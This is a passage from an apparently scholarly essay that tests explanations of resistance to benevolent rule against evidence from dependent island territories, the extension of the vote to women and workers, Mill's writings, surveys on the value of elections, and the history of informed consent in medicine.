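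Income figures for earlier years are scarce, so Bertram uses imports per head instead, because small islands buy more from abroad as they get richer. Among 38 islands with records back to 1900, the population-weighted average that year was slightly lower for islands that would end up non-sovereign than for those that would become sovereign. By the 1930s it was about twice as high. A simple average, which gives small, rich places like Bermuda more influence, already shows a two-to-one gap in 1900. On either measure, the gap appeared before the choice of status.

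Richer colonies may therefore have been more likely to stay. They may have had more bargaining power to keep links they valued, or colonial powers may have held on to profitable colonies and let the others go. A third factor could also have determined both income and political status. The individual cases are mixed. France kept New Caledonia, which is rich in nickel, but Nauru won independence despite its phosphate and strong Australian opposition. Tokelau has repeatedly resisted New Zealand's efforts to give it more autonomy.

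This uncertainty affects the evidence on both sides. If independence really cost each person thousands of dollars a year, each island's choice would show whether it was willing to pay that much for self-government. Without evidence that independence caused such a loss, we can't safely infer this from either choice. But a territory that left could expect to lose most of its transfers whatever happened to its growth rate. A vote to stay therefore shows that most voters valued a separate state less than the money, the passport and the protection combined, though they may still have placed some value on governing themselves.

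### Delegation that can be taken back

A defender of the authorship explanation can reply that voting to stay was itself an act of self-government. A woman who hires an accountant whom she can dismiss still runs her own finances. A territory that votes to let a metropole handle its defense and foreign policy, and can later vote for independence, seems to be in much the same position. The territory would be delegating powers it can take back, rather than being subject to paternalism. Since 1960, the United Nations has accepted freely chosen association or integration with another state as a legitimate end to colonial rule.

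Prinsen offers much evidence that islanders use the power they keep. When he wrote, twelve of the fourteen British territories had changed their constitutions since 2001, and New Caledonia had gone through ten different statuses since 1946. Greenland left the European Economic Community in 1985 while Denmark stayed in. The Faroe Islands, also part of the Danish kingdom, signed their own trade agreement with Russia. In 1997 Bermuda's parliament banned global fast-food chains, and the ban survived a challenge that went to the Privy Council in London. Aruba resisted Dutch pressure to recognize same-sex marriages for 15 years, which shows that a territory's self-government can come at the expense of some of its own people.

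Prinsen concludes that islanders now mostly set the terms of the relationship. Ferdinand and colleagues accept most of his evidence but think this conclusion goes too far. In 2009 Britain removed the elected government of the Turks and Caicos Islands on suspicion of corruption. French laws apply directly in Martinique, Guadeloupe and the other overseas departments. Puerto Ricans cannot vote for the American president while they live on the island, and their only representative in Congress has no vote. Metropoles that provide more money usually demand more control over how local governments spend it.

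The power to end a relationship is also different from the power to take back a single decision. Most territories can leave, at least on paper, but if leaving means losing a large part of the public budget, the governing state doesn't have to listen to them very carefully, and they have little control over particular decisions. For the Faroese, even the power to leave has been unreliable. They voted narrowly for independence in 1946, but Denmark did not accept the result, and a second consultation reversed it in 1948. They planned another vote on their status for 2001 and canceled it after the Danish government threatened to end its economic support.

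The Cook Islands and Niue come closest to full revocable delegation. They govern themselves, New Zealand acts for them in defense and foreign affairs only with their consent, and either side may end the association. Ferdinand and colleagues think this arrangement has left little demand for independence. That is what we would expect if people want authorship and already have it. But people who cared only about good results would also want an agent they could dismiss, in case it proved dishonest or incompetent. Revocable delegation explains how people who value authorship could vote to stay, but preferring it is not evidence that they value authorship.

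### Resentment in the Dutch Caribbean

Surveys reveal motives better than votes do. Ferdinand and colleagues draw on two linked surveys of the Dutch Caribbean, from 1998 and 2015. Respondents strongly preferred to remain in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, although they knew this let the Dutch make the final decisions about their future. They gave practical reasons, including financial support, security, the protection of democracy and human rights, and the Dutch passport. They also valued Dutch supervision of their own elected governments.

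The authorship explanation does not easily account for that last answer, because the respondents wanted outsiders to check decisions made by politicians they had chosen. The answer makes sense if they mainly wanted honest government and did not trust their own leaders to provide it. They had some reason for distrust. Curaçao's prime minister from 2010 to 2012 was later convicted of corruption, though he said the Netherlands had framed him.

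Resentment of the Dutch presence nevertheless rose considerably between the two surveys. In 2010 Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba became part of the Netherlands itself, roughly as overseas municipalities. The Dutch government then invested about €10,000 per inhabitant per year in them, at least ten times what it spent in the self-governing Dutch islands. But a separate survey of the three islands in 2015 found that many islanders felt disenfranchised and worse off than others, and some spoke of "recolonization" and even "modern slavery".

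This much money did not reduce the resentment, at least within five years. It should have if people objected to outside rule only because it was neglectful. But some of the islanders' complaints were about results, since they could compare themselves with people in the European Netherlands, who were still better off. Others were about the growing Dutch role in their government, and about culture and identity.

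Ferdinand and colleagues think that people in most of these territories want "true equality", meaning living standards and public services like the metropole's, along with acceptance as full members of the national community who can keep their own culture. Many people in the French territories say they feel like second-class citizens. In Puerto Rico's 2012 referendum, 61 percent of the votes in the official count were for American statehood and 5.5 percent were for independence, although Clegg and colleagues point out that excluding protest ballots inflated support for statehood. Those who voted for statehood wanted a bigger share in the government that already ruled them. This fits the equal-status explanation better than the authorship explanation, although a state's voters also gain some say over national policy. The demand for cultural autonomy is closer to authorship, since it means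 deciding some things locally even when the metropole would decide them differently.

### Norfolk Island

Norfolk Island, an Australian territory of about 2,200 people in the Pacific, used to govern itself through an elected assembly set up in 1979. By 2010 the island was deep in debt, and its government offered to give up self-government in return for Australian money. In March 2015 Australia announced that it would replace the assembly with a local council and arrange for the state of New South Wales to provide services.

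The assembly responded by holding a referendum that May. Voters said, by 624 to 266 (70 percent), that islanders should have a say in determining their political status. A voter could want that say and use it to choose Australian rule, so the result does not establish the overwhelming majority for keeping self-government that Ferdinand and colleagues describe. The referendum was not binding, and Australia still abolished self-government.

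Under the new arrangement, islanders could use Australia's public health insurance and welfare system from July 2016, and they began to pay Australian income tax. Opponents called the change "recolonization". They asked the United Nations to restore the island's autonomy and tried to have Norfolk added to the UN list of non-self-governing territories, but by 2020 they had not succeeded.

Australia is a rich democracy and was offering services that the island had struggled to pay for, so objections to its takeover are better evidence for authorship than a revolt against King Leopold would be. The evidence is still mixed, because islanders might have objected because of the new taxes, or because they expected officials in Sydney to understand the island poorly. The offer of 2010 also suggests that the island's leaders valued solvency more than self-government.

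Norfolk is a more straightforward example of what happens when power is delegated in the wrong direction, from a parliament to the people it governs. The Australian parliament had given the island its powers and could take them back. The islanders had voted in free elections for 36 years, but they had no legal way to stop it.

### Hawaii and New Caledonia

A vote can also misrepresent what a colonized people wants if other people outnumber them at the polls. Stilz uses Hawaii, which the United States annexed in 1898, as an example of a conquered people coming to affirm its government. She dates the statehood vote to 1954, but it took place in 1959, the year Hawaii became a state. More than 90 percent of voters favored statehood, but the only alternative on the ballot was to remain a territory, so nobody could vote for independence. Native Hawaiians were also a minority of the population by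 then. The vote is good evidence that residents preferred full membership in the United States to subordinate status. It was not a revocable delegation, because an American state has no right to secede.

New Caledonia has had the same problem for decades, and people have died over it. France took possession of the islands in 1853, forced the indigenous Kanaks into reservations and denied them political rights until 1946. A nickel boom between 1969 and 1974 brought in more settlers, and by the end of the 1970s every Kanak party supported independence. In the 1987 referendum, anyone who had lived in the territory for three years could vote. Burgos-Rivera explains that the FLNKS, the main independence coalition, boycotted the referendum because of this rule. Of those who took part, 98 percent voted to stay part of France.

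After years of violence, the two sides in New Caledonia and the French government agreed in 1988 and 1998 on a gradual transfer of powers, a restricted electoral roll and binding votes on independence. About 57 percent voted to stay with France in 2018 and about 53 percent in 2020. Independence parties then asked France to postpone the third vote, planned for December 2021, because many Kanak families were mourning relatives who had died in the pandemic. France refused, and the parties' supporters boycotted the vote. Turnout fell to about 44 percent, and more than 96 percent of those who voted chose to stay. Someone who saw only the 1987 and 2021 results would wrongly conclude that almost nobody in New Caledonia wanted independence.

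In May 2024 the French government's plan to widen the electoral roll for New Caledonia's provincial elections set off riots that killed 14 people and did more than €2 billion of damage (Tastan Sevinc, 2026, *Pro-France loyalists lead in New Caledonia's Southern Province election as turnout falls*). Each side had a democratic argument. Long-settled residents wanted the vote where they lived, and Kanaks feared newcomers would permanently outvote them in their own country. As in Stilz's imagined referendum across France and Libya, majority rule cannot settle which group's majority should count.

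France has tried to negotiate a compromise. A draft agreement reached at Bougival, near Paris, in July 2025 would have created a State of New Caledonia inside the French Republic, with France at first keeping control of defense, currency, policing and the courts. The FLNKS rejected it. The National Assembly then voted it down without debate on 2 April 2026, by 190 to 107, on a motion from a pro-independence New Caledonian deputy, according to Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026).

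Provincial elections in June 2026 left neither camp with a majority in New Caledonia's 54-seat Congress. Pro-independence parties won 26 seats, parties loyal to France won 24, and Éveil Océanien, a centrist party with roots in the Wallisian community, won 4 (Decloitre, *Official results confirmed for New Caledonia’s provincial elections*, 2026). The French government wants an agreement by the end of the year. Both main camps have hardened their positions, but Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), an article in a Basque nationalist weekly, raises the possibility that moderate independence parties and centrists could unite behind "independence-association", under which New Caledonia would become independent but keep a negotiated partnership with France.

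## The extension of the vote to workers and women

Trusteeship had a domestic counterpart in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, where men who could vote claimed to look after the interests of people who could not, including their own employees, wives and daughters. The Scottish philosopher James Mill made the best-known version of this claim in an essay on government that he wrote for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1820. He argued that a state could deny the vote to anyone whose interests were "indisputably included" in those of someone else. He said the interests of children were included in those of their parents, and the interests of almost all women in those of their fathers or husbands.

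The conclusion seems inconsistent with the rest of the essay. Mill held that people use power over others for selfish ends, so rulers must answer to voters who share the interests of the whole community. Yet he trusted husbands and fathers to look after other people's interests, which he did not trust kings or aristocrats to do.

In 1825 the Irish socialists William Thompson and Anna Wheeler attacked this inconsistency in *Appeal of One Half the Human Race*. Only Thompson's name is on the title page, but he wrote in the introduction that a few pages were Wheeler's own and the rest were their joint property. Wheeler had left an abusive, alcoholic husband, according to Duke University Libraries' *Anna Wheeler*.

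Thompson and Wheeler argued that if men do not abuse their power over women and children, then Mill's law of selfish power fails for three quarters of humanity, and his case for representative government fails with it. They also asked who would represent a woman with neither a father nor a husband, and they treated adult daughters and wives as separate cases. They then asked why either sex should lose its rights even if men and women did have the same interests, since a wife who shared all her husband's interests could just as well vote on his behalf.

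Most of this fits the distrust explanation. Thompson and Wheeler concluded that women would not get equal civil and criminal laws without equal political rights. But Thompson also wrote in his introduction that enlightened women wanted "the esteem of equals" and despised the tricks of the slave as much as the whims of the despot. A kinder husband could not have answered that complaint, so it is closer to the equal-status explanation. Thompson did not expect the vote to be enough, because he thought pregnancy and nursing would keep women poorer than men as long as people competed for wealth. He therefore wanted cooperative communities as well.

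### Rulers who loved the people they ruled

Unlike most colonial governors, many husbands and fathers knew and loved the people they spoke for, and suffered when their families suffered. The distrust and competence explanations both predict that people will resist such a ruler less than they resist a stranger. If women with affectionate and sensible husbands demanded the vote anyway, they probably had some other objection.

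Many women did demand the vote, but their reasons are hard to identify. A woman whose husband treated her well could still want a share of power over the legislature. English law gave husbands control of most of their wives' property until Parliament changed it in 1870 and 1882, and a happily married woman could want the vote for the sake of women who were not.

Campaigners gave several reasons for wanting the vote. Harriet Taylor Mill, in *Enfranchisement of Women* (1851), told British readers about a new political movement in America, started by women themselves rather than by male writers pleading for women who were indifferent. She denied that one part of humanity had any right to decide another part's proper sphere. In 1892 the American suffragist Elizabeth Cady Stanton told a congressional committee that the strongest reason for women's emancipation was each woman's responsibility for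 her own life. However much men wanted to protect women, she said, every woman had to make the voyage alone. This sounds like an appeal to authorship, though Stanton also thought that women needed to be able to steer because their protectors might fail them. Emmeline Pankhurst, who led the militant wing of the British movement, described the vote in 1908 as a symbol, a safeguard and an instrument. As a symbol of citizenship it matters for equal status, as a safeguard it matters to people who distrust their rulers, and as an instrument it is useful to anyone who wants better laws.

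Other women did not want the vote. In 1889 the British novelist Mary Ward published an appeal against women's suffrage signed by 104 women. They were content to vote for school boards and poor-law boards, but wanted to leave Parliament to men. In 1895 Massachusetts let women take part in a nonbinding referendum on whether they should vote in municipal elections. About 22,000 women voted yes and fewer than 1,000 voted no, but fewer than 5 percent of eligible women voted. Opponents had urged women to stay at home, so the result is as hard to interpret as the boycotted referendums in New Caledonia. It does suggest that most women in Massachusetts did not feel strongly enough about the vote to register and ask for it.

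Working men had less reason to expect affection from the people who voted in their place, and their campaigns put more weight on results. The Chartists, a British movement for universal male suffrage, claimed more than three million signatures for their 1842 petition, in which they complained about taxes, wages and the workhouse as well as limits on who could vote. The Chartist preacher Joseph Rayner Stephens had called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question". This fits the distrust explanation, since the Chartists blamed much of their poverty on laws made by landowners and employers.

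James Mill's son, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, thought that workers had also outgrown being looked after. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he described a theory that the rich should think for the poor and guide them as parents guide children. He objected that no privileged class had ever used its power in this way. He also predicted that workers who read newspapers, chose their own preachers and met in large factories would never again submit to paternal government.

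In May 1867, while the House of Commons was debating a bill to give the vote to many urban working men, Mill, then a member of Parliament, proposed to include women on the same terms. In his speech, which the Journal of Liberal History reprints as *John Stuart Mill on votes for women*, he responded to the claim that women's interests were safe with their male relatives. He said one could claim just as truly that workers' interests were safe with their employers. He also asked for a count of the women killed each year by their "male protectors". The House rejected his amendment by 196 votes to 73. Britain gave the vote to most women over 30 in 1918, and to women on the same terms as men in 1928.

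Mill told the House that "we ought not to deny to them, what we are conceding to everybody else". This complaint about women's exclusion depends on other people having the vote. If nobody could vote, women would have had no grounds for making it, but they could still have wanted to govern themselves. The complaint is therefore better evidence for equal status than for authorship.

### The good despot

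Mill's fullest discussion of benevolent rule is in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). There he gave two main arguments against the "common saying" that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed.

One of Mill's arguments was that people need the vote for protection, because others will disregard a person's rights and interests unless that person can and habitually does stand up for them. This can happen even when the rulers are not wicked. Mill doubted that members of Parliament meant to sacrifice workers to themselves, but he asked whether they ever considered a question from a working man's point of view. When they discussed strikes, most of them assumed that the employers were right. Mill thought the workers' view was sometimes just as near the truth and deserved a respectful hearing, though he did not claim that it was usually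 nearer.

The argument supports the distrust explanation when rulers are selfish, and the competence explanation when they are only ignorant. It would not apply to a ruler who was loyal to his subjects and understood their interests as well as they did.

Mill's other argument is meant to apply even to such a ruler. He imagined a despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything well, and asked what sort of people would live under him. Mill thought they would be passive, because absolute power implies passivity in its subjects. People with no say in public affairs have little reason to learn about them, so their thoughts and sympathies shrink to their own households. He concluded that in a country at all advanced, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy more. He gave the example of Augustus, whose mild rule he thought had prepared the Romans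 for the cruelty of Tiberius.

He considered a more liberal despot, who allows a free press and lets local councils run local affairs. Such a ruler would soon face a public with some opinions opposed to his. If he gave way to the majority, he would no longer be a despot. If he overruled it, the people he had taught to think for themselves would resent him, and he would have to suppress them or give up his power.

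In this argument, self-government is valuable partly for its effects on character. Energy and public spirit come from taking part in government, so Mill might not have objected to a despotism whose subjects developed them in some other way, such as by running their own businesses and clubs. But better decisions by the despot would not help, because the harm comes from his making all of them. The argument also depends on a factual claim about how political participation affects people, and voting every few years may not affect them much. Mill recognized this and wanted citizens to serve on juries and in parish offices as well.

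Later in the same book, Mill wrote that other people degrade a man when they take unlimited power over his destiny without consulting him, even if he does not notice. But he did not think that consulting people required giving them equal votes. He would have given extra votes to the educated and none to people who could not read or who lived on poor relief. He thought people had a right to feel insulted if they counted for nothing, but that only a fool would mind counting for less than someone wiser.

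### Mill on marriage and empire

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill accepted that there could be great happiness and affection under the absolute government of a good man, but he argued that "laws and institutions require to be adapted, not to good men, but to bad." A man did not have to prove he was fit for absolute power before he married. The law gave a husband's power to all men, including "the most brutal", and Mill saw no check on them except public opinion.

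The remark resembles Valentini's suggestion that people object to an imaginary good colonizer because they have learned a sound rule about real colonizers. A law that protects wives from violent husbands has to limit gentle husbands too, because nobody can reliably tell the two apart at the time of marriage. If somebody could, this argument would give no reason to restrict a gentle husband's power.

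In the last chapter Mill went further and asked his male readers to remember how it felt to come of age and escape the control of even loving parents. He then compared women to nations, asking whether any citizen of a free country would give up freedom in return for "good and skilful administration". Even a citizen who believed the offer, he thought, would find that "working out their own destiny" made up for a great deal of clumsiness in public affairs. Mill said that women felt exactly the same.

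This passage is the closest Mill comes to the authorship explanation, because he assumes that the administration is good and still expects people to refuse it. But what it shows is limited. Mill described the benefit as a compensation to the citizen's feelings, and someone deceived into thinking he governed himself would have the same feelings. Mill was also asking people who were already free, and they may have valued freedom because they were used to it.

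Mill did not extend the offer to India. He worked from 1823 to 1858 for the East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided it aimed to improve them and succeeded. *Considerations* applies the same standard to colonies that Mill thought unready for representative government. He believed colonies of European settlers should govern themselves.

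Both of Mill's arguments against the good despot seem to apply to India. He admitted that foreign officials understood their subjects badly, and that a people ruling another tended to exploit it like livestock. He concluded that trained administrators should govern India with little interference from Parliament or British settlers. He was less worried about passivity there, because he thought some societies first had to learn obedience or steady work, which a despot could teach them. But he also wrote, in a line that opens the Fraser Institute's *Mill's Considerations on Representative Government* (2023), that creating a desire for good institutions is part of preparing a people for them. By that standard, an Indian campaign for self-government would have shown that India was becoming readier for it.

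Mill is awkward evidence for the claim that reflection leads away from paternalism. Few people have thought about the subject for longer, and he ended up rejecting paternalism for English workers and women while defending it for Indians. A supporter of the claim can say that he was badly informed. He never visited India, spent his career in the company that ruled it, and relied on a theory of stages of civilization that few people would now defend. If poor information explains his view, fuller information would have changed it. But the supporter has to show that it does explain his view, rather than assume that Mill would have rejected colonial rule if he had reflected better.

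### Whether democracy is valuable apart from its results

Philosophers still disagree about whether Mill needed more than his argument from protection. Richard Arneson, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), holds that democracy is just only insofar as it produces just results. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and he thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. Parents have authority over a child only to the extent that it serves the people it affects, and on his view the same test applies to voters. He can still favor democracy, because the alternatives may produce worse results.

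Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) treats democracy as a tool, like a hammer, and reaches the more radical conclusion that we should adopt epistocracy, which gives more political power to people who know more, if some form of it turned out to govern better. Mill's extra votes for the educated were an early proposal of this kind. Brennan answers the objection that unequal votes are insulting by arguing that the vote is a badge of status only because societies have chosen to treat it as one, and that they could stop.

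Arneson and Brennan think women and workers were right to demand the vote if the men who voted on their behalf served themselves or judged badly. Their view fits the distrust and competence explanations. It also implies that if male voters had governed women as well as possible, women would have had no claim of justice to a vote.

Thomas Christiano defends equal votes on other grounds in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that people disagree about what justice requires, and that everyone's judgment is fallible and biased toward their own interests and experience. A ruler may believe that he gives everyone's interests equal weight, but his subjects cannot see that he does. An equal vote treats people as equals in a way they can all see. Christiano's worry about bias is close to Mill's argument from protection, but his demand for visible equality belongs with the equal-status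 explanation.

Kolodny defends democracy with the same claims against inferiority that he uses to explain objections to paternalism, so his case depends less on how well rulers judge. It also avoids the objection that one vote among millions decides nothing. An Englishwoman who got the vote in 1918 gained practically no control over Parliament, but her husband's vote gave him no more, and she now had the same opportunity to influence it as he did.

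Kolodny's account fits the suffrage campaigns well, since women were demanding something that the men around them already had. But taking the vote away from men would also have ended the inequality between the sexes, and suffragists did not ask for that, so they may have wanted a share in government as well as equality with men. Kolodny could answer that abolishing elections would have left everyone beneath an unelected government, which is another form of inferiority. We cannot tell from the campaigns which explanation is right, because nobody offered women a world in which no one ruled over anyone else.

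### What people would accept in exchange for elections

In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) put something like Mill's offer to 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States, using online surveys in 2021 and 2022. In this conjoint experiment, each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies whose features varied at random, chose one society from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10.

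Six features varied independently: the respondent's own income, the country's average income, its inequality, whether it had public health insurance, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, and whether people chose the national government in free elections. The researchers could therefore estimate how much each feature mattered with the others held constant.

Elections mattered most in all three countries. Respondents in Brazil and France were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose a society if it had elections, and those in the United States were more than 50 points more likely. Adserà and colleagues estimated how much income elections were worth to respondents by dividing the effect of elections on ratings by the effect of income. To accept a society without elections, Brazilians would have needed extra income equal to 168 percent of their country's average,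 compared with 219 percent for Americans and 236 percent for the French.

These averages include a minority who did not want elections. The researchers' model predicted that about a quarter of people would choose a society without elections over an otherwise identical one with them. In France, a slight majority would choose the society without elections if it offered public health insurance and rewarded effort while the democracy did neither. Most Brazilians and Americans would still prefer the democracy.

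The prices are less certain than the rankings. Respondents never saw an income above 1.25 times the average, so the researchers had to estimate the prices by extending a straight line far beyond the incomes they had tested. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) offered respondents in eight countries a much wider range of incomes and added safety from crime to the list of features. This newer paper, which has not been peer reviewed, puts the median American's price at 119 percent, about half the earlier estimate, though its summary gives about 200 percent.

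| Country | Price of elections, 2021–22 survey | Price of elections, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| France | 236% | – |
| United States | 219% | 119% |
| Brazil | 168% | – |
| Argentina | – | 170% |
| Mexico | – | 90% |
| South Africa | – | 80% |
| Philippines | – | 67% |
| India (urban in 2025) | – | 46% |
| Singapore | – | 41% |
| China (urban in 2025) | – | 27% |

*Prices are percentages of average income in the respondent's country. The earlier figures are averages based on ratings, and the later ones are medians based on choices.*

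The change between surveys may partly reflect their design. In the earlier experiment, extra income equal to the national average raised the chance of choosing a society by about 10 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points in the later one. People may give income little attention when it hardly varies, which would make everything else seem more valuable relative to income.

The differences between countries matter more for predicting what people would want on reflection. Respondents valued income and safety to a similar degree across countries, but how much they valued elections depended heavily on where they lived. A respondent's country accounted for 54 percent of the explained variation in how much they valued elections, compared with 28 percent of that variation for income and 30 percent for safety. Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to praise free elections in an online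 survey, and they had never voted in a free national election. They might come to value elections more with experience, but Americans might equally value them less if they had grown up without them.

Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, ran a similar experiment in six countries, including Egypt, India, Japan and the United States, and found much less variation. In most cases respondents preferred a country with free and fair elections even if it was poorer, more corrupt or had worse health care. Safety was the exception, since they generally preferred a very safe country without elections to a very dangerous one with them.

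None of this shows that people value elections for their own sake. Adserà and colleagues interpret their 2023 estimate as the value of elections apart from any effect on the other features in the experiment. That rules out respondents choosing elections only because they expected higher incomes or public health insurance. But the descriptions did not mention torture, censorship or corruption, and a respondent could reasonably expect more of all three from a government that nobody could vote out. The descriptions also left out who would rule and whether the income would last. The 2026 experiment added the fear of walking alone at night, which has more to do with criminals than with the police.

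Chu and colleagues come closer to isolating the value of elections, because they also varied corruption, civil liberties, limits on the executive and the treatment of minorities. Elections still mattered when respondents could see how a country performed on all of these. *Elections Without Constraints?*, a study of more than 35,000 people in 32 countries, finds that people consistently give priority to free and fair elections, but that limits on executive power appear less central to them. If people wanted elections mainly as protection, they would probably also value courts and legislatures that can restrain a leader. But they may think that the power to dismiss a leader is protection enough, or want a leader they support to face few limits, as voters in some weakening democracies seem to.

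The experiments weaken one version of the equal-status explanation. Nobody could vote in the imaginary societies without elections, so no respondent would have ranked below fellow citizens as women once ranked below men. Most respondents still wanted elections. They may have objected to standing below an unelected government, distrusted it, or wanted a share in governing. To separate the last two motives, researchers would have to convince respondents that the unelected government would always be honest and capable, which is hard to do in a short description of an imaginary country. Laboratory experiments on decision rights can fix the outcomes in advance, but they involve much smaller decisions.

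## Informed consent in medicine

Doctors are closer to the good ruler in philosophers' examples than colonial governors or Victorian husbands were, because they usually know far more about disease than their patients and most of them want the patient to recover. For centuries they decided how much the patient should know. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a President's Commission report which the US Congress requested, quotes a Hippocratic text advising physicians to conceal most things from the patient while attending to him. The Commission traces the same attitude through professional codes of ethics into the twentieth century.

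Informed consent requirements forbid much medical paternalism. A doctor may treat a capable adult only if the patient agrees after learning what the treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives. The law makes exceptions, such as for emergencies and some involuntary psychiatric treatment. If patients rejected the authority of honest experts who were trying to help them, distrust cannot fully explain why paternalism declined.

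### Abuse in research

Consent rules have two histories. The better-known one is about abuses in medical research and has little to do with paternalism. After an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German doctors for experiments on prisoners, its 1947 judgment set out a code that made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard, published *Ethics and Clinical Research*, which described 22 studies that had put people at risk, often without their knowledge. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients without telling them what the cells were. In 1972 the Associated Press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. The researchers let the men believe they were receiving treatment, and withheld penicillin after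 it became the standard cure. In 1974 Congress passed a law to protect research subjects.

The distrust explanation accounts for all of this. The researchers wanted knowledge and exposed other people to harm to get it, so their subjects needed protection whether or not they cared about authorship.

The President's Commission found that none of the leading court decisions on consent to treatment cited the Nuremberg Code or any other research code. It described the rules for treatment and research as having developed separately until they required much the same thing. The change in ordinary medicine therefore needs an explanation other than the research scandals.

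### What doctors told cancer patients

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of physicians at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago. According to Tomori, Angelos and Bennett, in *Communication*, ninety percent preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, and even those who did tell them often avoided the word "cancer". *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* gives Oken's sample size as 219.

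In *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 members of the medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 percent preferred to tell patients they had cancer. That figure may be too high, since doctors who disliked telling patients may have been less willing to answer. But even if everyone who didn't reply preferred silence, about 37 percent of the staff would have favored telling, compared with roughly 10 percent in Oken's survey. The two surveys also covered different hospitals, which is harder to correct for. Surveys of other doctors suggest that the change was real, though they asked different questions. In 1953, 31 percent of physicians surveyed in Philadelphia said they always told patients the details of their diagnosis. In the President's Commission's national survey,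 published in 1982, 56 percent said they always discussed diagnosis and prognosis, and another 42 percent said they usually did.

Doctors who withheld a diagnosis mostly did so for the patient's sake, because they feared that the shock would destroy hope. One Philadelphia physician described an apparently healthy man who lost interest in life when he heard his diagnosis and declined steadily until he died. Tomori and colleagues accept that these doctors believed they were doing what was best.

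They were wrong about what most patients wanted. In a 1950 study by William Kelly and Stanley Friesen, 89 of 100 cancer patients preferred to know, as did 82 of 100 patients without known cancer. Time magazine reported that 85 of the cancer patients already knew their diagnosis, and people who already know may be reluctant to wish they didn't. But when Otis Bowen, a general practitioner in a small Indiana town, asked 477 of his patients what they would want if they ever had cancer, about 96 percent wanted to know, according to Time.

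The general public seemed less sure when asked about somebody else. In surveys for the American Cancer Society in 1948, 1955 and 1962, between 60 and 64 percent of Americans gave a clear yes when asked whether a doctor should tell "a person" who has cancer about the diagnosis. Like the doctors, many people apparently wanted the truth for themselves but doubted that others could bear it.

Doctors were probably also wrong about how the truth would affect patients. The President's Commission found little evidence that informing patients was more dangerous than not informing them, particularly when the doctor was tactful. In several studies, patients who heard beforehand about their surgery and recovery needed fewer painkillers and left the hospital sooner.

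This is good evidence for the competence explanation, because the doctors were well-meaning experts who misjudged both what their patients wanted and what would help them. But a doctor who learned of these mistakes could start telling patients the truth for their own good, without changing his mind about who should choose the treatment.

A few patients who had received good treatment described what they still objected to. *The Machinery of Authoritarian Care*, a study of a 1970s British television play about a breast cancer patient, discusses letters that women wrote to the newspaper columnist Marjorie Proops. The women condemned callous treatment by medical staff, but generally thought the operation had left them better off. One wrote that losing a breast was better than losing your life. Their position resembles Ruth's once Daniel's accounts are in order and his investments are doing well.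 Still, a kinder surgeon who made all the decisions might have satisfied many of them.

### Why doctors changed

Research on patients does not seem to have persuaded the doctors. Most doctors in both surveys said they based their policy on clinical experience, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions from it. Novack and colleagues thought doctors in both periods acted on emotional conviction, and the later group said they were less likely to be swayed by research.

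Better treatment is a plausible reason why doctors became more willing to tell patients they had cancer. U.S. News & World Report's *Rising Hope in War on Cancer* (1965) described experimental pumps that could let doctors irradiate the blood of leukemia patients outside the body, and radiation treatment for patients breathing high-pressure oxygen. A doctor who can offer treatment has less reason to hide a diagnosis, and a patient who comes back every week for radiation will probably guess it. Health campaigns had also begun to teach people the warning signs of cancer so that they would see a doctor early, which made the word "cancer" harder to avoid.

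Fear of lawsuits probably mattered less, at least at first. By 1971, American appellate courts had decided only about 90 cases in which consent was a major issue, and consent came up in 3 percent of surveyed malpractice claims from 1975 and 1976. Most such suits were about risks a doctor had failed to mention, not a concealed diagnosis. But doctors may fear lawsuits out of proportion to their number, and the President's Commission thought this fear was leading some to recite long lists of technical risks.

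The Commission also points to a wider change in American society since the early 1960s, when people began to insist on their rights as voters and consumers and to distrust experts and powerful institutions. This cause is the most favorable to the argument from history, because it involves people changing their minds about authority. But the change may not have reached far into hospitals. The sociologist Charles Bosk, whose 1979 book on the training of surgeons is quoted in *Making Health Care Decisions*, found that the quality of a patient's consent had no effect on how surgeons judged one another. Doctors also remained guarded about death. In the case of advanced lung cancer, 13 percent of doctors in the Commission's survey would have given the patient a straight statistical prognosis, although 85 percent of the public said they would want a realistic estimate of how long they had to live.

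### What the courts required

Judges gave their reasons in writing, so court rulings are a better record of motive than doctors' habits. English common law treated an unwanted operation as battery, even if the surgeon meant well. Courts in the United States, and then Britain, later added a duty to inform patients.

| Case | What the doctor had to do | What the court appealed to |
|---|---|---|
| *Schloendorff* (New York, 1914) | Get the patient's consent to the operation | Self-determination |
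| *Salgo* (California, 1957) | Disclose the facts needed for an intelligent consent, with some discretion for frightened patients | Both self-determination and welfare |
| *Natanson* (Kansas, 1960) | Disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose | Self-determination, though the profession set the standard |
| *Canterbury* (District of Columbia, 1972) | Disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant | Self-determination, with a narrow exception for welfare |
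| *Montgomery* (United Kingdom, 2015) | Disclose those risks, any others that mattered to this particular patient, and reasonable alternatives | Self-determination, with a narrow exception for welfare |

Mary Schloendorff said she had agreed only to an examination under ether, and that the surgeon removed a tumor while she was unconscious. In her case, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to his own body. The sentence became famous, but Schloendorff lost because the court held that the hospital was not liable for what the surgeon had done.

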